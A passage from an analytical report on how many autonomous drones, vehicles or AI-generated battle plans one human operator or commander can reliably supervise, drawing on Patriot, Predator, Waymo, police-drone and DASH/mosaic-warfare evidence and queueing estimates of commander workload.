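Lower workload is not enough, because software could reduce it by hiding information or making decisions that the operator should review. The operator might then feel comfortable while missing serious mistakes. DIU also wants operators to clearly understand what the system is doing and why. Evaluators could test this by stopping a mission at unexpected moments and asking operators where each vehicle is, what it is doing and which one has a problem. They could also give the software an order it is likely to misinterpret and see whether the operator catches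 the mistake before the vehicles move.

The competition's schedule is also a concern, because the military might commit to a system before outside researchers have seen how its operators performed. Results will come only after the competition ends, and the department had published none when it described the competition in November 2026. But the best entrants can go straight to contracts for large-scale fielding, according to ExecutiveGov. The maximum number of vehicles will probably attract the most attention, but it would be much more informative alongside the number of support staff, the mission scores with smaller fleets and the problems that operators missed.

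| Trial | Vehicles | Operators | Support staff | Human measures | Who evaluated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Postgraduate School, 2015 | 50 real aircraft | 2 | Professors, reservists, interns and students | None in the news accounts | The school that built the system |
| OFFSET, 16 November 2021 | 103 deployed over the shift, including simulated ones | 1 | Safety spotters, battery crew, dispatcher operator and others | Ratings of workload, stress and fatigue; body, voice and noise sensors | Members of the team that built the system |
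| OFFSET, 18 November 2021, afternoon | 110 deployed over the shift | 2 | As above | Ratings and partial sensor data for one commander | Members of the team that built the system |
| Live-munitions test, reported in 2026 | 3 armed drones | 1 | Not stated | None in the news accounts | No independent evaluation reported |
| Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, 2026 | Mixed fleets; numbers not yet published | 1 intended | Not yet published | Effect on operator workload; results not yet published | Evaluators for the defense department |

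## Records from systems in use

Systems in daily use run for years with ordinary crews, so their records can reveal failures too rare to turn up in a trial. A trial lasts hours or days, and participants usually know that something is about to happen.

### Four Predators under one pilot

The US Air Force tested one-to-many control with the Predator, a drone that can watch a site for many hours and fire missiles. A Predator normally had one pilot and one sensor operator, who handled the camera. In September 2005, according to DefenceTalk, testers in southern Nevada used a new ground station to have a single pilot control two Predators for two days, then four Predators for two more days. The Air Force called this multi-aircraft control.

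According to *Now, the Predator Four-Ship* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, one pilot controlling four Predators could attack a target with one aircraft while the other three circled. Each aircraft kept its own sensor operator, so four Predators needed five people instead of eight. This reduced the number of pilots by 75% but the total crew by only 38%. The magazine also quotes an Air Force general, who explained that sensor operators could handle simple jobs, such as monitoring a site, and the pilot could take over for an airstrike.

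This division of labour works as long as only one aircraft needs the pilot at a time, as when one fights while three circle. If each of the four needs the pilot 10% of the time, at unrelated moments, two or more will do so at once about 5% of the time, or 75 minutes a day. If each needs the pilot 25% of the time, the overlap rises to 26%, or more than six hours a day. Aircraft supporting the same battle would need the pilot simultaneously more often, because their busy periods would coincide.

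Multi-aircraft control seems to have spread slowly. Six years after the tests, *Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control* (McGrogan and Schneider, 2011) still described it as a proposal, prompted by demand for drones growing faster than the supply of pilots. McGrogan and Schneider modelled a Predator pilot's workload and used feedback from active drone pilots to check the model and set a threshold for saturation. Overlapping demands on pilots are a plausible reason for the slow spread, but the test results alone can't confirm it.

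The Air Force also lacked a reliable figure for how many crews ordinary operations need, which made it hard to calculate how many a new ground station would save. GAO, Congress's audit agency, later recommended that the Air Force update its optimum crew ratios for remotely piloted aircraft and set a minimum ratio.

### How a Patriot battery shot down a friendly jet

The Patriot is a US Army system that detects aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. Its semi-automatic mode uses management by consent, while its automatic mode uses management by exception, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it.

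John Hawley, an Army psychologist, worked with the Patriot system for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an older system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where traffic is much heavier and misidentification much more likely. Early guidance was not to use the automatic mode, but the Army came to rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot units used it against Iraqi missiles that arrived too fast for people to control each step.

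During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in what Hawley counts as 11 engagements. The first was a British Tornado, which the system had classified as a missile that homes in on radar. Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch, so they kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The second shootdown happened under this arrangement:

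1. Electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist.
2. The tactical director, who oversaw several batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. He only wanted to prepare for a possible shot.
3. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.
4. Near the expected intercept point, the interceptor switched on its own seeker to look for the ballistic missile. It found a US Navy F-18 instead and destroyed it.

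Because the launchers were on standby, nothing could launch until a person readied one, which turned the human veto into a kind of approval. The director did not realise, or did not remember, that his order to ready a launcher would count as approval. In semi-automatic mode, the same order would have been harmless. Anyone who commands several automated units at once could make this mistake, and a display that showed "ready will fire" beside the order might have prevented it.

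The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the director because it believed he had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight and argues that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. The board's own findings support him, since it criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking and problem solving. Such training is poor preparation for dealing with a false missile detection.

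Hawley had warned about these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper. The Army, complacent as an organisation, did not prepare crews for them. It reduced crews' training and experience level, and encouraged them to trust the system without question. After the shootdowns, a general asked how to establish vigilance after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are so poor at monitoring and intervening that reliable supervision of a complex automated weapon may be too much to expect, and that a badly trained crew in effect leaves the system fully automatic.

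Hawley is judging events that he predicted, and nobody has compared how crews with different training respond to the same false missile. But similar errors have recurred in later tests of Patriot software, especially when a test departed from its script, so the evidence is not limited to two incidents. The Army now teaches operators to question the system's classifications and has added oversight of decisions to fire. According to Hawley, it has not substantially lengthened training, and it still moves people to other jobs before they become proficient.

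More human control also has drawbacks. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get that approval. No more came during the invasion, so the restriction was never tested against one. Hawley himself supports a high level of automation against a mass missile attack, which could overwhelm operators who tried to control every shot.

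### Small groups in Ukraine

In Ukraine, it is established practice for one person to direct a small group of drones, as in the three-drone attacks that used Swarmer's software. The company has also run tests with 25 drones, but these don't show that a frontline unit could launch, coordinate and replace that many under fire.

Pasika probably allows larger groups because its drones can circle while they wait for targets. If the drones have 20 minutes of flying time left and an operator takes 40 seconds to choose each target, the operator could assign up to 30 drones before they run out of power. In practice the number would be lower, because targets move and the enemy shoots at circling drones.

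The operator who credited Pasika with helping to stop massed assaults is a better witness than a manufacturer, since he had to depend on the system. But successful attacks are easier to remember and publicise than drones that ran out of power while waiting. His account also can't show how many of the assaults would have failed without Pasika. Ukrainian units have good reasons not to disclose failures, too.

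### Four police drones per pilot

US rules normally prohibit one person from flying several small drones at the same time. ASSURE (2021), a research alliance that works for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), expected package delivery, firefighting and infrastructure inspection to benefit from a change to this rule. The FAA can waive the rule for individual applicants. Its *Certificate of Waiver* for one Maryland applicant, for example, lets a person act as pilot or visual observer for more than one small drone at a time.

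The Las Vegas police have a waiver for one pilot to fly up to four drones. Skydio's *Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department*, a summary by the drones' manufacturer, lists these conditions:

- The drones must stay within 200 feet of the ground, unless they are within 50 feet of a structure.
- They can fly no more than three miles away.
- They can fly over people only if they carry a parachute.
- Visibility must be at least half a mile, and the drones must stay clear of clouds.

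Most of these conditions limit the harm if the pilot misses something, rather than making the pilot's job easier. For example, a parachute slows a drone that fails while the pilot is looking at another.

By March 2026, police in New York, San Francisco, Omaha and other places had similar approvals, according to DroneXL (2026). The FAA still reviews public safety applications case by case. Autonomy Global's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders* reports that the FAA typically allows about four drones per pilot, depending partly on how automated the drones are. That is a cautious regulatory limit, and it doesn't show how many drones a police pilot could supervise or how often all four are in the air.

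Some companies have permission for more, including Sunflower Labs, a security drone maker with a waiver for six per pilot. Design Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver* adds that six drones in the air can support at least 18 installed systems, because each drone can fly for up to eight hours a day. This works only if the drones take turns. If a storm set off alarms at ten sites at once, the pilot could send drones to six of them while the other four waited. An advertised ratio of 18 drones to one pilot would therefore be three times the number the pilot could legally fly at once.

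These ratios may change. In July 2026, the FAA sent a final rule on flights beyond the pilot's sight to the White House for review (Harrison 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). Under its earlier proposal, the agency would still have judged multi-drone operations case by case, according to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*.

### Remote help for driverless cars

Driverless car companies employ agents who advise the cars remotely. When a car reaches an unusual road closure, for example, it might send an agent a query about whether it can drive around the cones. Waymo (2026) disclosed in February that it had about 70 of these agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars.

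That is a much larger number than in most of the drone experiments, but Waymo's agents do much less. They answer requests from the cars. Software passes each request to a free agent, who usually needs only seconds before being available again. In its letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo adds that the car resolves the great majority of requests itself before an agent replies. Because agents don't watch particular cars or look for problems, they can't miss a problem by looking at the wrong car, but they can still give a wrong answer. If a car doesn't detect that it needs help, there may be nobody to notice.

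The fleet also includes parked and charging cars. Waymo's cars together drive over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles every hour. If they average 15 miles per hour, about 1,600 are moving at any moment, which is 23 per agent.

Even this figure is a poor measure of how much help the cars need. Suppose each answer takes 30 seconds. If the agents are busy half the time, they answer 4,200 requests an hour, or one for every six miles driven. If they are busy 5% of the time, they answer one for every 57 miles. The ratio of agents to cars is the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires knowing how often the agents help. Senator Edward J. Markey's office reports in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that all seven companies he questioned refused to disclose this. Waymo also treats its operator-to-vehicle ratio as confidential, although it publishes the two numbers needed to estimate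 it roughly.

Companies choose what to publish, and some of it is less informative than it looks. Motional reports in its letter that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. This suggests that its cars have become better at avoiding obstacles, but the total number of interactions could have risen or fallen. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, in the letter that opened the inquiry, cites an anonymous former Waymo operator who reportedly intervened around 30 times a day, while the company reported 21 disengagements over more than 600,000 miles in 2020. The two figures may count different things, which is a good reason for a common definition.

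The letters are more useful on how the companies organise the work. Zoox tracks how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, takes cars out of service to match the fleet to the staff available. As a last resort, Tesla's staff can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, but they can't help another car while doing so. Working hours vary widely. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, has 12-hour shifts (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*), while May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Neither company has published error rates that would show whether the difference matters.

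Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave it incorrect information, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Every company claims that its cars would reject dangerous advice. A car can easily reject a path that runs into a cyclist it has detected, but it is less able to reject a wrong answer when it requested help because it couldn't interpret the scene. The person and the software are therefore not two fully independent checks. The incident shows that both can fail together, but a single case can't show how often.

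### Near misses, comparisons and enemies

Patriot's record before 2003 shows how easily people can miss a warning. During the 1991 war, there were anecdotal reports that the automatic mode had nearly caused the system to fire on friendly aircraft. Patriot shot down no friendly aircraft in that war, and the Army became more confident in the system. A log of those close calls might have revealed the problem 12 years earlier. Similarly, when an operator notices a drifting drone just in time, there may be no record of it unless someone deliberately collects such cases.

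Operating records also rarely compare different numbers of vehicles per operator. Waymo reports that, over 127 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. This is evidence about the cars' safety, but it doesn't show whether 70 agents are too few, enough or more than necessary. To find out, Waymo would have to run similar cars on similar roads with different numbers of agents, and compare how long requests waited and how often agents answered wrongly. It could do this quite cheaply by varying its staffing between shifts.

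Civil operators also do not face an enemy. A driverless car that loses contact can usually pull over, and a police drone can fly home. A military drone that stops and waits may be an easy target, and an enemy who knows that operators are the bottleneck can try to make many vehicles need help at once. The closest civil equivalent is something like a citywide power cut, which could put out hundreds of traffic lights and send a burst of requests to the same 70 people. Records of how long cars waited during such bursts would be more relevant to armed forces than the average ratio of agents to cars.

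## What the evidence implies for commanders of mosaic forces

*Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020) suggests that the US Navy could replace a group of three destroyers with one frigate and several uncrewed vessels. Each vessel would do less and cost less than a destroyer, but they could combine in more ways, so an enemy would find it harder to predict their next move. The study came from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a US think tank. DARPA sponsored it, and Patt had been deputy director of the DARPA office behind the mosaic concept.

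Dividing up a force leaves its commander with more units than a staff could easily manage by traditional planning. Clark and colleagues would therefore have software share the work:

1. The commander describes a task, including its location, timing, priority and acceptable risk, and estimates the enemy's strength.
2. The software lists the units it can reach, and the commander chooses which of them it may use.
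3. Each unit bids for the task according to its distance, speed, condition and equipment, much as a ride-hailing app matches drivers with passengers.
4. The software simulates different combinations and proposes one or more plans, each with its own units, tactics and movements.
5. The commander approves a plan, or changes the task and asks again.
6. The units report when they finish, when they cannot continue, or when something the commander specified happens, such as the arrival of an unexpected enemy force.

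Commanders would control only the units they could communicate with, and the software would divide a large force into cells small enough for one person to manage. Many of these commanders would be junior officers with little or no staff. Clark and colleagues expect that reviewing plans will limit how many tasks one commander can handle. They acknowledge that units could move out of position, lose contact or be destroyed while the commander decides, but they expect decisions to take much less time than in traditional planning.

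### What the wargames tested

The think tank ran three wargames set in about 2035. In the hardest one, US forces had to weaken a network of radars and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya. One team had conventional forces and made its own plans. The other had mosaic forces and a simplified version of the control software, which offered three plans per turn. Each turn represented two to six hours of fighting.

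The mosaic team planned faster and took more actions at once. In the third game, only the mosaic team carried out its strategy of rapid attacks in several places. It lost more units than the conventional team, but they cost less than a third as much.

These results depend on generous assumptions. Clark and colleagues assumed that engineers had solved the main problems of supply, communications, control software and autonomous vehicles. The enemy followed a script, so it could not time its attacks for when the commanders were busy. The mosaic team also had more people than the conventional team, which the researchers acknowledge might have helped it plan more actions.

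The games provide even less evidence about human supervision. Clark and colleagues describe the players only as participants, so the players' command experience is unclear. They measured planning time and the number of simultaneous actions, but not workload or situation awareness. They judged trust by whether participants accepted the software's plans, and most did so quickly. But participants tended to accept the proposed units and tactics "without significant question or analysis", which Clark and colleagues attribute to the simplified software.

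Teams chose between plans using the software's scores, even though the scores were not a true measure of what the force could do. A player who just picked the highest score would have appeared to trust the software. The researchers don't mention planting bad plans, so the games can't distinguish well-founded trust from automation bias.

Players questioned some of the stranger combinations of units, asking how the units would communicate, how they would move and why each one was necessary. A player who disliked a plan could only change the task and run the software again. This rule stopped players from falling back on familiar tactics, but it also prevented them from correcting a single bad detail directly.

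### How a commander's job differs from an operator's

Commanders choose a mosaic force's goals, but most experiments gave participants their goal, so these studies provide little evidence about how well people choose goals while supervising machines. The experiments more closely resemble the rest of a mosaic commander's job.

| Commander's task | Closest task in experiments | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
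| Describe a task for the software | Calling a play | The software interprets it differently |
| Choose between plans | Accepting or rejecting an agent's plan | Accepting a wrong plan that looks sensible |
| Answer questions from groups | Handling requests from several vehicles | Long waits when the commander is busy |
| Notice a group that has not reported its problem | Monitoring several vehicles on a map | Missing the problem entirely |
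| Decide what the force should achieve | Very little | Largely unknown |

Queues should affect commanders as well as operators, because waiting time depends on how often questions arrive and how long they take to answer. Commanders are also likely to miss events, as participants did in the experiment with four aircraft. A group may follow its orders into danger without reporting a problem, because its software doesn't detect one. Experience and rank are unlikely to prevent overreliance on imperfect software, since researchers have found automation bias in experts and in teams.

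Other findings may not transfer as easily, because a senior commander has a staff who can divide up the questions and check plans separately. The staff would help less if they all looked at the same recommendation, and the junior commanders in the mosaic proposal would have few people to help them.

Commanders may also have more time. A nine-minute wait takes up less than 4% of a four-hour operation, but it could take up almost all the time available to hit a missile launcher that will move in ten minutes. Experiments with fast-moving vehicles are therefore a better guide to hitting the launcher than to running the four-hour operation.

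Many military missions depend on several people's decisions. Edwards (2026), in *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment*, reports that the Air Force officers who manage air battles have no authority to carry out space or cyber operations. A plan that combines an airstrike with a cyberattack may therefore need decisions from two people. If each decision takes two and a half minutes on average, including the wait, getting one after the other takes an average of five minutes. Clark and colleagues recommend giving related tasks to one commander, but this works only if that person has authority over all of them.

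In most experiments, a program generated events at random or on a schedule, but a real enemy might jam communications, send decoys and attack a supply base within the same few minutes.

### Why questions per hour matter more than vehicles

Suppose a commander supervises 12 groups of vehicles under machine control. On average, each group sends a question every 20 minutes, and the commander takes one minute to answer it. Questions arrive independently, groups keep working while they wait, and the commander has no other duties.

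With 12 groups, the commander receives 36 questions an hour and is busy 60% of the time. The simplest queue formula gives an average wait of 1.5 minutes. With 18 groups, the commander receives 54 questions an hour and is busy 90% of the time, and the average wait rises sixfold to nine minutes.

The number of vehicles does not appear in this calculation.

| Force | Vehicles | Questions per hour | Minutes per question | Commander busy | Average wait |
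|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 groups of 5 | 60 | 36 | 1 | 60% | 1.5 minutes |
| 12 groups of 50 | 600 | 36 | 1 | 60% | 1.5 minutes |
| 18 groups of 5 | 90 | 54 | 1 | 90% | 9 minutes |
| 6 groups of 5 on a confusing mission | 30 | 54 | 1 | 90% | 9 minutes |
| 12 groups of 5 with harder questions | 60 | 36 | 1.5 | 90% | 13.5 minutes |

A commander with 30 vehicles on a confusing mission is much busier than one with 600 vehicles whose groups send fewer questions. Harder questions can also overload a commander even if their number stays the same.

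The nine-minute figure depends on groups continuing to work and raise new questions while they wait. If each group stops until it gets an answer, the average wait with 18 groups is about two minutes. But between two and three groups are then stopped at any given moment, which could be worse than a long queue if they are within range of the enemy.

### What the Air Force trials measured

Since 2025, the US Air Force has tested AI tools for planning air battles in short experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second experiment, in summer 2025, the software produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams without it, according to Henley (2025, *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy*).

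Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* describes the software as about as accurate as people. A commander who spent ten seconds on each of 6,000 solutions would need almost 17 hours to review them, so software would have to choose which ones the commander sees. The commander might never learn that it had left out the best one.

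The same Air Force article mentions a tool whose recommendations were valid 70% of the time. A single adjustment would have raised this to more than 90%, which is encouraging for developers but also means that one flaw caused about two-thirds of the tool's errors.

The third experiment, in September 2025, gave the most detailed results. Six companies and an Air Force team provided software, and military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. According to DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, people typically took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software could produce plans in under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were valid.

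The comparison favoured the software in several ways. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the project, told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems and only an hour to solve them (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026). Participants had to remember about 20 pages of briefing material. The company with the best tool had reformatted its data and translated the written guidance for the software. The comparison also set the best of several tools (97%) against typical human performance (48%).

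Even with these caveats, the software is impressively fast and might reduce the total number of bad plans. At 19 minutes each, a person could make about 25 plans in eight hours, and if 52% were invalid, 13 would be bad. If the best tool produced 15 plans an hour, it would make 120 in the same time, with only three or four bad ones. However, a commander would have to find those few among more than 100 good plans, and people tend to check less carefully when software is usually right.

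The published figures compare plans made by software with plans made by people, but they do not show how often a person approving the software's plans catches a bad one, which matters most for a mosaic commander. One participant told DVIDS that some of the plans were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust in the software. Her trust seems reasonable if she found and fixed the other 20%, but the results do not show how reliably participants did so.

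The Air Force continued these experiments in 2026. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions and better teamwork between people and software in a May trial. In July, a Space Force officer led a mixed crew in another DASH experiment. Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports a researcher's statement that workload data collected there showed similar demands on air and space personnel. The article gives no figures, so it is unclear how busy the crew was or whether the software helped.

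### The best cases for and against very large forces

Optimists can argue that the number of vehicles will hardly matter once commanders give tasks to groups and software chooses and coordinates the vehicles. DARPA's *Mosaic Warfare* compares the commander to a football coach who picks players and calls plays. Clark and colleagues are more moderate and expect the number of tasks to limit a commander. Analysts at the Hudson Institute argue that mosaic warfare may be the most effective military use of AI.

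The optimists' case works only if larger groups don't generate more questions. Suppose the 12 groups still generate 36 questions an hour about their missions, but each vehicle also has a problem every ten hours that the software can't solve. With 60 vehicles, this adds six questions an hour, and the commander is busy 70% of the time. With 600, it adds 60 questions, and the commander has 96 minutes of work every hour. To keep the workload for 600 vehicles the same as for 60, the software would have to reduce these problems to one per vehicle every 100 hours. Its reliability has to improve in proportion to the size of the force, unless commanders can abandon vehicles that fail.

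Sceptics can accept that group orders save work and still expect supervision to fail, because problems often arrive together. If jamming makes all 12 groups send an extra question at once, a commander who is normally busy 60% of the time needs about 30 minutes to clear the backlog, because new questions keep arriving. With 18 groups and a commander who is normally busy 90% of the time, clearing the backlog takes about three hours. One such burst in a ten-hour day would barely change the average number of questions per hour.

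Software faults could have the same effect. Grosvenor and colleagues cite experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main concern about several systems failing together is a fault that every identical copy shares.

Sceptics also worry that commanders will go from approving plans to merely monitoring the system. A commander who has approved 50 good plans in a row may only glance at the next one, so the system would in practice act on its own unless someone objected. John Hawley, the Army psychologist who studied Patriot crews, had similar doubts, though he was not writing about mosaic forces, whose commanders would do more than wait for an alarm. But Clark and colleagues themselves expect commanders to examine plans closely at first and accept them more readily as the software improves.

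Military officials often respond that a human will always make the final decision. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commands the squadron that hosts the DASH experiments, said the same to SIGNAL Media but added that the number of available decisions was growing "faster and faster". A person can remain formally responsible for every decision without having time to consider each one.

The sceptics have the stronger case on present evidence, because operators have missed problems and checked poorly in both experiments and accidents, while nobody has shown that software can handle nearly all of a large force's exceptions in combat. Their case is weaker for slow operations, where a commander can take ten minutes over a plan without losing much.

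An experiment could distinguish between the two views by independently varying the number of vehicles, the number of questions per hour and how closely the questions cluster. If optimists are right, performance should stay about the same when the force grows from 60 to 600 vehicles and the software handles the extra failures. If sceptics are right, performance should fall sharply when the same number of questions arrives in bursts, and commanders should miss more planted errors after a long run of good plans. The experiment would need to use experienced commanders and measure both how often they approve a bad plan and how fast they work.

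### Requirements that a trial could test

Control software should limit how many decisions are waiting for a commander at once, not just the number of units. If questions take one minute to answer and the average wait should not exceed two minutes, the commander can be busy at most two-thirds of the time, which allows 40 questions an hour, or 13 groups that each send three an hour. Testers could double the rate of questions during an exercise and check whether the software moves groups to another commander before the queue gets too long. The software should move only a few groups at a time, because sudden changes in the size of a force can affect accuracy and leave workload ratings that don't match the new demands.

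Reserve operators could help with bursts that exceed the limit. In the jamming example with 12 groups, a second person helping from the start would cut the catch-up time from about 30 minutes to less than nine. If that person first needs five minutes to understand the situation, catching up takes about 12 minutes, so reserves should follow the mission before anyone needs them. They should also have no groups of their own, since jamming that overloads one commander may overload neighbouring ones too. An exercise could measure how soon a reserve gives correct answers, not just how soon one reaches the screen.

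Every request for approval also needs a default outcome in case the commander doesn't answer. Suppose an answer is useful only if the commander starts on the question within five minutes. In the example with 12 groups, about 8% of questions, or three an hour, would wait longer than that. With 18 groups, 55% would, or almost 30 an hour. Designers of the larger force would therefore have to plan for late approval as a routine event.

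What a vehicle should do by default when its commander doesn't respond depends on the task. A search might continue, a convoy might stop under cover, and permission to attack should normally expire. An enemy can exploit any of these defaults. If permission to attack expires, for example, an enemy can prevent attacks by overwhelming the commander with other problems. Commanders should therefore choose the defaults before the mission and be able to see which ones are about to take effect.

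A late approval can also be dangerous, because the plan may no longer fit the situation. Before acting on it, the software should check that the chosen units still exist, remain in contact and can reach their positions in time. Testers could destroy a simulated unit while its plan awaits approval and confirm that the system withdraws the plan or warns the commander.

Finally, crews need to rehearse failures, including plans that are wrong but look sensible. Such rehearsals are hard to make realistic. If 3% of plans are bad, as with the best tool in the third DASH experiment, a crew would have to review about 1,000 plans to see 30 bad ones. If trainers made one plan in five bad, the crew would need to review only 150, but it would soon learn to check more carefully than in a real operation. Planting a few errors at unpredictable times during months of ordinary training would show more accurately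 how well crews catch bad plans.

Exercises should also combine failures, such as a bad plan that arrives during a burst of questions while some units are out of contact. Clark and colleagues recommend that future wargames use a live enemy team, mainly to find out whether mosaic forces confuse opposing commanders. Such a team could also try to attack when the mosaic commander is busiest.
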